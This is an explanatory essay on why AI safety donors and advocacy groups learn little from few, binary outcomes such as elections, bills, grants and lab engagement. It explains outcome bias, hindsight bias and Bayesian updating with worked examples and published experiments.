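# Judging AI safety strategy by decision quality when outcomes are few and binary

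## The bets AI safety groups make and why they teach so little

AI safety organizations are the nonprofits, research institutes and political committees that try to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause catastrophic harm. Most depend on donations, and a few large donors supply much of the money. One of the biggest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

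Election money is a newer and smaller stream of funding. It goes mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups fighting over US AI policy, reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms by November 6. Committees that want more AI regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and committees on the industry's side, which want a single federal law in place of state rules, spent the other $27.9 million.

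Much of this money goes into bets, in which an organization commits funds, staff or reputation to an effort whose result it does not control. It then sees one outcome, such as a candidate winning, a governor vetoing a bill or a company keeping its old policy. Donors ask whether the bet was a good idea and whether to make it again. That outcome is much weaker evidence on both questions than it seems.

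### Four kinds of bet

Elections give the cleanest results because each has a winner, who is usually known within days. In November 2026 the Public First network, a set of pro-regulation committees whose affiliated nonprofit received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic, backed the Democrat Manny Rutinel in Colorado's 8th congressional district, who won, and the Republican Carlos De La Cruz in Texas's 35th, who lost. A campaign lasts several months to a year, and the whole US House is elected only every second year, so many results arrive at once, with long gaps in between. By Gage's account, Leading the Future, the main super PAC network on the industry's side, entered three competitive general-election races in 2026. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two committees hostile to AI-industry money, targeted five and six candidates respectively, and Gage names nine whom Public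 First backed. Excluding primaries and averaging over the two-year cycle, each group gets between one and five results a year.

A bill succeeds if a governor or president signs it and fails if it dies in committee, loses a vote or is vetoed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill he had sponsored. Most state legislatures sit for only part of the year, and a contested idea often needs more than one session. California's governor, for example, vetoed one major AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. An advocacy group that works seriously on one or two bills at a time will see one or two results in a year, and sometimes none.

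It is hard even to say what the result of a grant is. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, takes around 100 scholars a year, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Careers take years to show up in that figure, and employment is only an intermediate result. The funder wants safer AI, which nobody can measure yet. Even a large funder that makes many grants and gets plenty of progress reports may get no clear evidence in a typical year of whether a particular grant made AI safer.

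Lab engagement means trying to change an AI company's conduct through funding, board seats, advice, staff or public pressure. The company either changes what it does or doesn't. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board, and people still argue about what that achieved. Safety advocates also disagree about what would count as success. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate between persuading AI developers to stop advancing capabilities and making sure that the developers considered most responsible stay in the lead. If one of those companies pulls ahead, one side will count it as a success and the other as a failure. An organization might run one or two such efforts at once, and several years can pass between results.

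### A good bet that usually loses

Suppose you can pay $1 for a 40% chance of receiving $5. Most people who take this bet will lose their dollar, but it is still an excellent offer because its expected value, the average result over many plays, is a profit of 0.4 × $5 − $1 = $1 per play.

Another ticket costs $1 and has a 60% chance of paying $1.25. It wins more often than it loses, but the buyer loses 25 cents a play on average (0.6 × $1.25 − $1 = −$0.25). Anyone who chose between the two tickets by how often they win would buy the wrong one.

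Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the chooser knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making it. By that definition, buying the $5 ticket is a good decision even when it loses. The idea is old in decision analysis. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) makes a similar point with poker, where the correct play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%, and good players expect it to lose often. As a general rule, this ignores the stakes and would reject the $5 ticket, which is the better buy despite its lower chance of winning.

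Crossing the quality of the decision with the result gives four cases:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision:** $1 for a 40% chance of $5 | Collects $5, in 40% of plays ("deserved win") | Loses $1, in 60% of plays ("bad beat") |
| **Bad decision:** $1 for a 60% chance of $1.25 | Collects $1.25, in 60% of plays ("dumb luck") | Loses $1, in 40% of plays ("just deserts") |

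The names in quotation marks come from Mark Otto's *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians in Amstat News. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage of the four, because people get their reward before they notice the process was flawed.

The table is easy to fill in when the odds are printed on the ticket. In real decisions, someone has to estimate the prior win probability, which is the chance of success that was reasonable to assign before the result, and people can disagree about it long afterwards. Otto gives an example from wildlife management in which the model that officials used to set hunting rules still recommended a generous season in a dry year with low duck counts. The technical team accepted the recommendation, but later learned that none of the regulators who acted after them had taken the full season. Otto leaves open whether the team had decided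 well or had benefited from the regulators' caution.

Political bets also differ from lottery tickets in that a donor can get the result it wants without betting, because the candidate may win without its help. The donor is paying for the counterfactual effect of its spending, which is the difference the spending makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a group spends $2 million on a House race and raises its candidate's chance of winning from 40% to 45%. The expected value of the spending is 5% of what the seat is worth to the group, minus $2 million, so the bet makes sense only if the group values the seat at more than $40 million. If the group made this bet in 100 such races, its candidates would win about 45 of them, and about 40 of those wins would have happened anyway.

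The 2026 midterms show how hard it is to tell whether political spending changed the results. Most of the candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave. Hiscott and Hendrycks also call it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but larger shares named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

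### Why the feedback is so poor

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that learning from experience which strategies work takes accurate and immediate feedback, which managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often do not get. Results come late and are hard to trace to one action, and noise makes them unreliable. Decision-makers often have no information on how the other option would have turned out, and most important decisions happen only once.

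Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish kind environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate and links results to the right actions, from wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. They retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts always came true because he was carrying the disease from patient to patient on his hands.

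AI safety bets give poor feedback because trials are few, results are yes-or-no and slow to arrive, and opponents and circumstances change between trials.

The shortage of trials matters because luck evens out only over many trials. Someone who plays the $5 gamble once has a 60% chance of ending up behind. After three plays the chance is 22%, and after ten it is below 5%. Most AI safety groups have only one to three trials. Even nine races in a single year count as fewer than nine independent trials, because the same national swing can affect them all. All four of the Democrats whom Gage lists for Public First won, and four of the five Republicans lost, which is roughly what one national swing would produce whatever the network had done. Small effects are especially hard to detect. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect),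 a researcher who only counted wins would need about 1,500 races with the spending and 1,500 similar races without it to detect a rise in win probability from 40% to 45%. That is far more races than a US House election provides, since the House has 435 seats.

A yes-or-no result also leaves out most of what happened. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat, lost his congressional primary in June 2026 by a few thousand votes, but a tally of wins and losses would show a thirty-point loss the same way. Similarly, a bill vetoed after passing both chambers and a bill that dies in its first committee both count as "did not become law".

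Delay is worst for grants and lab engagement. A funder that pays for researcher training in 2025 may not learn until the 2030s whether those people did useful work, and it has to set several more budgets before then. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to nearly triple between 2025 and 2026. That may well be the right decision given how fast AI is moving, but Coefficient Giving made it before most results of the 2025 grants could be known. Long waits also make it harder to tell what caused a result. By the time a company changes a policy, it may also have had a new chief executive, lawsuits and a scandal, and every group that lobbied it can claim credit for the change.

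Opponents also learn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported a few days before the November vote that AI super PACs were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. A safety group that had worked out in the spring how to run against AI money faced somewhat different spending by the fall, and its own campaigning may have been part of the reason. Baron and Hershey give the example of someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck and gradually learns what share of them is red. That works only across a series of similar draws, and in politics the conditions keep changing. The next election has a different president, different opponents and voters who have had two more years of using AI.

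More trials would not fix all of this. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish random noise, which they consider compatible with a "kind" learning environment, from a systematic mismatch between the situation where people learned something and the one where they apply it. They note that larger samples might not help with a systematic mismatch. In their example, a personnel manager relies on a hiring test that worked well in the past, unaware that the pool of applicants has since changed. Similarly, a group could study every AI-related race of 2026 carefully and still learn rules that fail in 2028.

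### What the wrong lesson costs

One risk is copying a strategy that succeeded by luck. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed the credit almost at once. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published in September, found that AI donors were closely following the crypto industry's approach to elections. It estimated that they had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups, and its list of donors included Anthropic as well as OpenAI and the investors who oppose most regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that when Brown ran again, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won. Neither result settles whether the approach works, because Brown lost in a year when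 Republicans carried Ohio easily and won in a Democratic wave. But the AI donors made their commitments when only the first result was known.

The opposite risk is dropping a sound strategy after bad luck. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect: people avoid an option that went badly once, so they never see the later results that would have corrected their first impression. This mistake is harder to catch than sticking with a bad strategy that got lucky, because the bad strategy will probably lose eventually if people keep using it. A funder who abandoned any approach after two straight failures would have a 36% chance of giving up on the $5 gamble after its first two plays. The ticket that loses 25 cents a play on average has the same chance of starting with two straight wins.

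## Outcome bias: when a result wrongly changes the verdict on a decision

Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result even when the result gives no information about how well the decision was made. Donors who copy a lucky strategy or drop an unlucky one have let a result change their opinion of a decision. That isn't always a mistake, because people can learn from a result that a decision was better or worse than it looked.

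### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew when choosing. Judge information is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, and it usually includes the result. Joint information is what both know. The actor and the judge can be the same person at different times, as when a campaign director looks back on a lost race.

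Suppose an AI safety group spends $2 million on a House race and loses. A donor who never saw the group's private polls has to guess what they showed. If they showed the candidate 15 points behind, the decision was probably poor and a loss was likely. The loss is therefore some evidence that the polls were bad and the decision was poor. Now suppose the donor has seen every poll, memo and budget the group had, and knows what chance of winning they implied. The donor learns nothing more from the result about what the group knew when it decided, so the donor should rate the decision the same after a loss as after a win.

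Few donors are in that position. The group chooses what to hand over, and after a loss it has a motive to pick the most flattering memos. Baron and Hershey accept that judges may have to rely on results when they have little other information, especially if decision-makers have reason to misrepresent what they knew.

The weight a result deserves depends on what is in dispute. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a result is evidence to the extent that one side's version of the facts makes it more likely than the other side's does. Suppose an operation kills 8% of patients, and one patient dies. If the only question is whether the surgeon thought hard enough about the 8% risk, the death isn't evidence for either side, because the risk was the same whether or not the surgeon did. But if the question is whether the surgeon overlooked an allergy that raised the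 risk to 40%, the death is strong evidence, because the oversight would have made a death five times as likely.

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks results can be informative even to a judge who has all the actor's evidence, because people are often unsure what their evidence supports. In an example from *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, you have data on a chemical and a rare cancer but have forgotten part of the formula for analyzing the data. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%, so you settle on 50%. If the person then gets cancer, you should become much more confident in the first version, although you have learned nothing new about what anyone knew beforehand. Similarly, a donor and a campaign could share the same polls and both be unsure how to adjust them for turnout. A loss would be evidence for the adjustment that made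 the candidate look weaker.

This objection matters for political bets, where the probabilities are someone's estimate, but not for Baron and Hershey's main experiments, where participants were told the probabilities. Hedden also grants that people can shift their views further than a result warrants.

A result should change a judge's rating of a decision only to the extent that it reveals something about information the judge lacked, or about how to interpret the information the judge had. The result can still change what a group does next. If a group sensibly tried an untested kind of advertisement and it failed, the group may have good reason to try something else without concluding that the original decision was foolish.

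### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates 15 short medical cases, 14 of which formed pairs that differed only in the result. In one pair, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one case, and the man dies in the other. In other cases, the patient made the decision, the heart condition was replaced with a liver ailment, or the decision concerned diagnostic tests.

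The students rated the thinking behind each decision on a seven-point scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision to operate on the heart averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs, the average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the two versions equally in 46% of comparisons, rated the success higher in 44% and rated the failure higher in 9%. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

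Afterwards the researchers asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven had still rated successes higher on average, and so had all four students who said they had ignored the results.

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment is closer to a donor's problem, because its 111 student participants had to say whom they would trust with the next decision. Each imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck, won, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. Thirteen participants became more willing to let that student keep deciding and one became less willing. When the student made the same choices and lost both times, three became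 more willing and 12 less. But the student who lost had made the better choice, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck was a reason to switch and drawing a red card was a reason to stay.

Twenty students are a small sample for such a widely cited finding. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 online participants. They preregistered the study, recording their main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Each participant saw only one result, as people usually do outside a laboratory. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8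 large.

Aiyer and colleagues also found a gap of 0.64 among people who said results shouldn't count, though this figure is rough because the group had only 44 people. Most of the others thought results should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). By contrast, seven out of eight students told Baron and Hershey that results shouldn't count. If Aiyer and colleagues' larger sample is the better guide, many people judge decisions by results because they think they should, and appealing to their own standards won't stop them.

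The replication used a single medical scenario. Participants had to correctly state whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which may have drawn extra attention to the result. Neither study had a group that rated the decision about the heart operation without knowing the result, so it isn't clear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

People even give credit for results that the decision didn't affect. Lewis and Simmons, in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, asked 403 people to rate a purchase of raffle tickets. Some imagined they held 60 of the 100 numbers, bought ten more for $10, and won a $200 gift card with one of their original numbers. Others imagined they held 30, bought ten more, and lost. In both versions, the extra tickets raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points, which made them worth $20, but didn't change the result.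 Participants rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 after the win and 3.18 after the loss. A super PAC that spends money on a candidate who would have won anyway can get credit for the win through the same mistake.

Lewis and Simmons think that people anticipate how they will feel about a decision afterwards, and that this distorts their choices before there is any result. In one of their scenarios, the head of a small financial company can pay for a lobbying campaign against a harmful regulation. Some participants read that the campaign would cut the chance of the regulation taking effect from 96% to 81%, and others that it would cut it from 19% to 4%, a reduction of 15 percentage points in both cases. Across eight scenarios of this kind, the odds that people would agree to pay were about 1.5 times as high when they were already likely to succeed.

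Outcome bias also occurs outside imaginary raffles and operations. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which journal reviewers were more likely to recommend a manuscript with positive results than an otherwise identical one without them, which supports outcome-blind review. They also cite evidence that basketball coaches show the bias, changing line-ups even after narrow losses.

### Why results have this effect

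One explanation is that the result makes the arguments for one side more salient. A death during surgery draws attention to the risk of operating, and that risk still looks important when people try to imagine not knowing about the death. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 students to rate the importance of arguments for and against each choice. When a physician's decision to operate turned out well, the students gave relatively more weight to the arguments for it. When the patient made the decision, they still showed outcome bias but no such shift, so salience can't be the whole explanation.

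Participants' explanations of their ratings in the replication also fit the salience account. When the physician made the decision and the operation failed, 29 participants raised ethical concerns, often that the patient should have decided. Only 16 raised ethical concerns when the operation succeeded, although the physician had made the decision in that version too.

People may also be over-applying a good rule. Bad results often come from bad decisions, and people used to relying on that may keep doing so where it can't hold. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants seemed to treat luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

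Regret about the rejected option can also affect how people rate a decision. In one experiment, students rated a man's choice to take a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated it 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won, although he got $200 in both cases.

Aiyer and colleagues suggest that results change what people consider normal. Participants who had just read that the operation succeeded were somewhat more likely to think that most people would choose it. The researchers estimate that this accounts for about 15% of the bias, but they hadn't planned that analysis in advance and call the result very early evidence.

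### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias means believing, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. Participants who knew how a scenario had ended estimated the probability that people without that knowledge would give to the ending. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities uninformed people actually gave. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", a term that PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005) highlights in its summary of the study for people who work on patient safety. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that a history of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the research. The history described how people blamed the naval commander for missing warning signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

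Hindsight bias changes the estimate of how likely a win was beforehand, whereas outcome bias can change the rating of a decision even when that estimate stays the same. A board member who says after a lost race that the seat was never winnable may be showing hindsight bias. If the member instead agrees that the chance was 40% and that this justified the cost, but still calls the bet a mistake because it lost, the member is showing outcome bias.

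Outcome bias can be hard to separate from hindsight bias. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one scenario, a strawberry farmer houses workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that a flood is unlikely this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others read that it flooded and killed a worker and two children. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, and they considered the farmer more negligent and more blameworthy. The researchers' analysis suggested that most of the extra blame came from the higher probability estimates, which points to hindsight bias.

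Kneer and Skoczeń then added an expert witness who put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The gaps in judged probability and negligence shrank and were no longer statistically significant, but people still blamed the farmer more if the flood had happened. The remaining gap in blame looks like outcome bias, though some of it could still be hindsight bias, because more than half of the participants put the probability above 5% even after reading the expert's figure. The heart operation is a cleaner test, at least in the replication, because participants had to state the 8% death rate correctly before rating the decision.

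### Moral luck

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made moral luck a standard problem in philosophy with a pair of papers in 1976. Two people drive to work equally carefully. A child runs in front of one car and is killed, while the other driver hits no one. Many philosophers think we blame the driver who hit the child more, even though we believe that people are responsible only for what they can control.

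This puzzle is about what the drivers deserve, while outcome bias is an error in judging how well they chose. Someone can consistently believe that the first driver owes the child's family something without believing that the first driver drove any worse than the second.

Cases are difficult when one word covers both questions. In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's scenarios, a man testing a repaired car speeds through an intersection on a normally deserted highway. In one version nobody is there, and in the other he hits a car and injures its driver. When participants compared the two versions, 90% rated him equally negligent in both and 86% equally blameworthy, but only 48% thought he deserved the same punishment. Negligence is the closest of these to decision quality. About half the participants thought on reflection that the result should affect punishment, so a harsher penalty after a bad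 result isn't necessarily outcome bias.

Blame is more ambiguous. When people compared the two versions of the flood story, most blamed the farmer equally in both, but the average blame ratings still differed (d = 0.49). A donor who says that a campaign director is "to blame" for a vetoed bill may mean that the director chose badly, or only that the director should answer for the loss, so anyone reviewing the decision has to find out which the donor means.

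### Findings to treat with caution

People who judge decisions by their results are not necessarily wrong to do so. A manager who rates colleagues this way may be making a reasonable guess about what they knew. Hershey and Baron themselves argued in 1992 that research on judgment by outcomes had often failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that judging by results is worth studying whether or not it is an error. It may be, but only studies that control what the judge knows can show an error.

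Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) reported in *Nameless + harmless = blameless* that people judge an unethical act more harshly when it happens to cause harm, especially if they can identify the victim. This paper has a more serious problem, because other researchers have challenged data from its first author, the behavioral scientist Francesca Gino. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, Max Bazerman states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies. He never had access to the raw data and doesn't have what is needed to reproduce the results.

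Bazerman also took part in a replication of one of the studies. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports in its abstract that the main preregistered analysis failed to confirm the original finding. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that he had lost faith in the 2010 paper's claims and no longer stood by them. None of this proves that anyone falsified the 2010 data, but it is reason enough not to rely on the paper. The same caution is sensible for a 2009 paper on results and ethical judgment by Gino, Don Moore and Bazerman, which later work often cites alongside the 2010 paper.

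The evidence for outcome bias doesn't depend on either paper. Gino had no part in Baron and Hershey's experiments, the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, the raffle study or the flood study. The failed replication also asked people to rate how ethical an act was, not how well someone chose under uncertainty.

### What reduces the bias

Kneer and Skoczeń cite an earlier study in which participants showed hindsight bias even after learning about it. Their own experiments tested three other remedies. Some participants estimated the probability of a flood before learning what happened. Others read both possible endings and then learned which one was real. A third group read the expert's statement that the chance of a flood had been 5%. The table gives the gap in ratings between the flood and no-flood versions, as Cohen's d.

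| Remedy | Gap in blame | Gap in deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None (two separate runs) | 0.70 and 0.94 | 1.18 and 1.22 |
| Estimate the probability first | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's probability | 0.38 | 0.63 |

When the researchers pooled these results with those from the speeding scenario, reading both endings and reading the expert's figure each clearly reduced the gaps in judged probability, negligence and blame. Making an estimate first did not reliably reduce the gaps in negligence or blame, which suggests that forecasting a race in advance may not be enough to keep the result from biasing a later review. Participants who had made an estimate could give a new one once they knew the result, and those who learned of the flood gave higher numbers. A written forecast that reviewers have in front of them may work better, since it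 is closer to the expert's statement, but these experiments didn't test that.

Another approach is to consider the decision-maker's intentions before rating the decision. Ovul Sezer, Ting Zhang, Gino and Bazerman reported in a 2016 paper that this reduced outcome bias. Gino's three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors that Sezer and Zhang collected and analyzed all the data and that only those two had access to the files, so the paper doesn't share the 2010 paper's data problem.

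The evidence for all of these remedies comes from short scenarios, and Kneer and Skoczeń's scenarios are about accidents rather than political bets. The most effective remedy for judgments of blame also requires a trustworthy probability estimate. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose their experts carefully because an expert's estimate has so much influence. In a House race or a fight over a bill, the only estimate on record may come from the group that wanted to make the bet. If its staff put the chance of success at 60% when the evidence supported 30%, holding reviewers to the 60% would protect a bad decision from fair criticism.

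## How much a single win or loss can tell

Even if a result doesn't change the judgment of a decision, it can still be evidence about whether the strategy works, which a group needs to know before using it again. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often a good strategy wins than a poor one.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a group's campaign strategy is either good, and wins 40% of similar contests, or poor, and wins 20%. A good strategy is twice as likely as a poor one to win (0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2) and three-quarters as likely to lose (0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75). These numbers are likelihood ratios, meaning the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio below 1 counts against the first hypothesis.

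Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A group that is 50% confident in its strategy has odds of 1 to 1. A win doubles the odds to 2 to 1, which is 67%. A loss cuts them to 0.75 to 1, which is 43%. (Odds of x to 1 are a probability of x ÷ (x + 1).) So a win should raise the group's confidence by about 17 percentage points, and a loss should lower it by about seven.

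A win moves confidence further than a loss because it is less expected. At 50% confidence, the group should expect to win 30% of the time. A win would raise its confidence to 67% and a loss would lower it to 43%, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 50%. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) explains why the average matches the starting confidence. If a rational person could foresee that new information would shift a belief in one direction on average, they should already have shifted it. It is therefore a mistake for a campaign director to say that the next race will strengthen the case for the strategy whether it is won or lost.

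Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting odds. After a loss, a donor who was 80% confident in the strategy should drop to 75%, and a skeptic who was at 20% should drop to 16%. They can agree on how strong the evidence from the loss is and still disagree about the strategy almost as much as before.

Suppose the group wants odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, that its strategy is good. Each result multiplies the odds, so it is easier to add logarithms. A win adds 0.6931 to the natural logarithm of the odds and a loss subtracts 0.2877. If the strategy is good, the average gain per contest is 0.4 × 0.6931 − 0.6 × 0.2877, or about 0.1046. The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so the group needs about 2.996 ÷ 0.1046 ≈ 29 contests on average. (The true figure is slightly higher because the last win usually takes the odds past 20 to 1.) A group with one to five results a year would need between six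 and 29 years, and longer if several of its races depend on the same national swing. Five wins in a row would be enough, but a good strategy starts that way only 1% of the time.

The example also overstates how informative one result usually is, since few campaigns double anyone's chances. Suppose the $2 million of House spending either raises a candidate's chance of winning from 40% to 45% or has no effect. A win multiplies the odds that the spending works by 1.125 and a loss multiplies them by 0.917, so a group that starts out 50% confident that it works ends up at 53% after a win or 48% after a loss. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 580 races, even if the group could know that 40% and 45% were the only possibilities. The margin can add some evidence, but a single win or loss alone provides almost none.

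### When one result is strong evidence

Some failures should lower confidence in a plan much more. Suppose an advocacy group brings a bill to a committee vote after its staff have counted a comfortable majority. The bill passes 95% of the time if the plan is sound and 50% of the time if it is unsound, perhaps because the staff mistook politeness for promises. A defeat is then ten times as likely if the plan was unsound (0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10). A group that was 50% confident its plan was sound should fall to 9%, and one that was 80% confident should fall to 29%.

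The table shows how far one result should move someone who starts at 50%.

| Chance of success if the plan is sound | Chance of success if it is unsound | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | 53% | 48% |
| 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

There is a limit to how far one failure can lower the odds that a plan was sound. A failure multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of failing if the plan is sound divided by the chance of failing if it is unsound. The second number can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't fall below the first. If a sound plan fails 60% of the time, one failure can cut the odds by at most 40%, even if an unsound plan always fails. If a sound plan fails only 5% of the time, one failure can cut the odds by as much as a factor of 20. A surprising failure therefore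 deserves more attention than an expected one, and a group with time for one thorough review should usually review the "safe" vote it lost rather than the long shot that failed as predicted.

A surprising failure is strong evidence against a plan only if some plausible mistake would have made the failure much more likely. If a sound plan succeeds 95% of the time and an unsound one 94%, a failure will surprise everyone but should barely change their minds, because it was nearly as unlikely either way. In the committee example, the plausible mistake is the bad vote count, which the group can check.

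People tend to adjust too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes an experiment in which a computer picked one of two decks of cards, each equally likely. The 500 online participants saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers varied how much the decks differed, and so how much the card revealed. Participants treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. They overrated cards that should have moved their estimate from 50% to less than about 64%, and underrated stronger ones.

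An ordinary loss in the 40-against-20 example is weaker evidence than that point, and the lost committee vote is much stronger. According to the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, a typical participant would overreact slightly to the ordinary loss, dropping from 50% to 41.5% when the right answer is 42.9%. After the tenfold loss, the same person would underreact by more, dropping only to about 16% when the right answer is 9%.

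Those participants knew exactly what was in each deck. A donor doesn't know the likelihood ratio for a lost primary, so errors outside the laboratory could be much larger. Augenblick and colleagues also found the pattern in more than five million transactions on a sports prediction market. Prices generally moved too much early in an event, when news was weak evidence about the result, and too little near the end. In another part of the experiment, people underreacted to the number of cards they saw. A donor with the same habit would overreact to one lost race and underreact to a record of 30.

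### Long shots and hits-based giving

The last row of the table describes a bet that almost always fails even when it is a good one. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, defended such bets in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". It treated two $1 million grants as equally promising: one that was sure to prevent 500 premature deaths, and one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 but would otherwise achieve nothing. Each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation. Open Philanthropy said it was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough, because a few enormous successes would make up for many failures, as in venture capital.

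Open Philanthropy's examples of successful philanthropy include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. These cases were chosen because they succeeded. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem of survivorship bias in a footnote, but replied that these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields even before their famous gifts. That helps a little, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the failures.

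If a funder makes ten such bets, each with an independent 10% chance of success, all ten will fail 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If the bets were worthless, all ten would be certain to fail. The likelihood ratio for ten failures is therefore 0.35, which lowers 50% confidence in the funder to 26%. Four losses in the 40-against-20 example would lower it slightly more.

A more realistic worry is that the funder's bets are about half as good as it thinks. If each had a 5% chance, ten straight failures would happen 60% of the time. The ratio is then 0.58, and confidence in the funder's estimate falls only from 50% to 37%. The difference matters because, at 5%, the long-shot grant would be expected to prevent 250 deaths, half as many as the boring grant's 500. Failure alone does little to separate good long shots from bad ones, and it would take 56 failures in a row to reach 20-to-1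 odds in favor of the 5% estimate.

A success separates good long shots from bad ones much better than a failure does. If good long shots succeed 10% of the time and bad ones 1%, a single success multiplies the odds that the bet was a good one by ten. That holds only if the success would not have happened anyway, and if the funder didn't choose what to count as a success after seeing the results.

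An obvious objection is that this reasoning makes the funder's claims untestable, because the funder can always say that it expected each failure and that the big success is still to come. An industry super PAC could excuse a string of lost races the same way.

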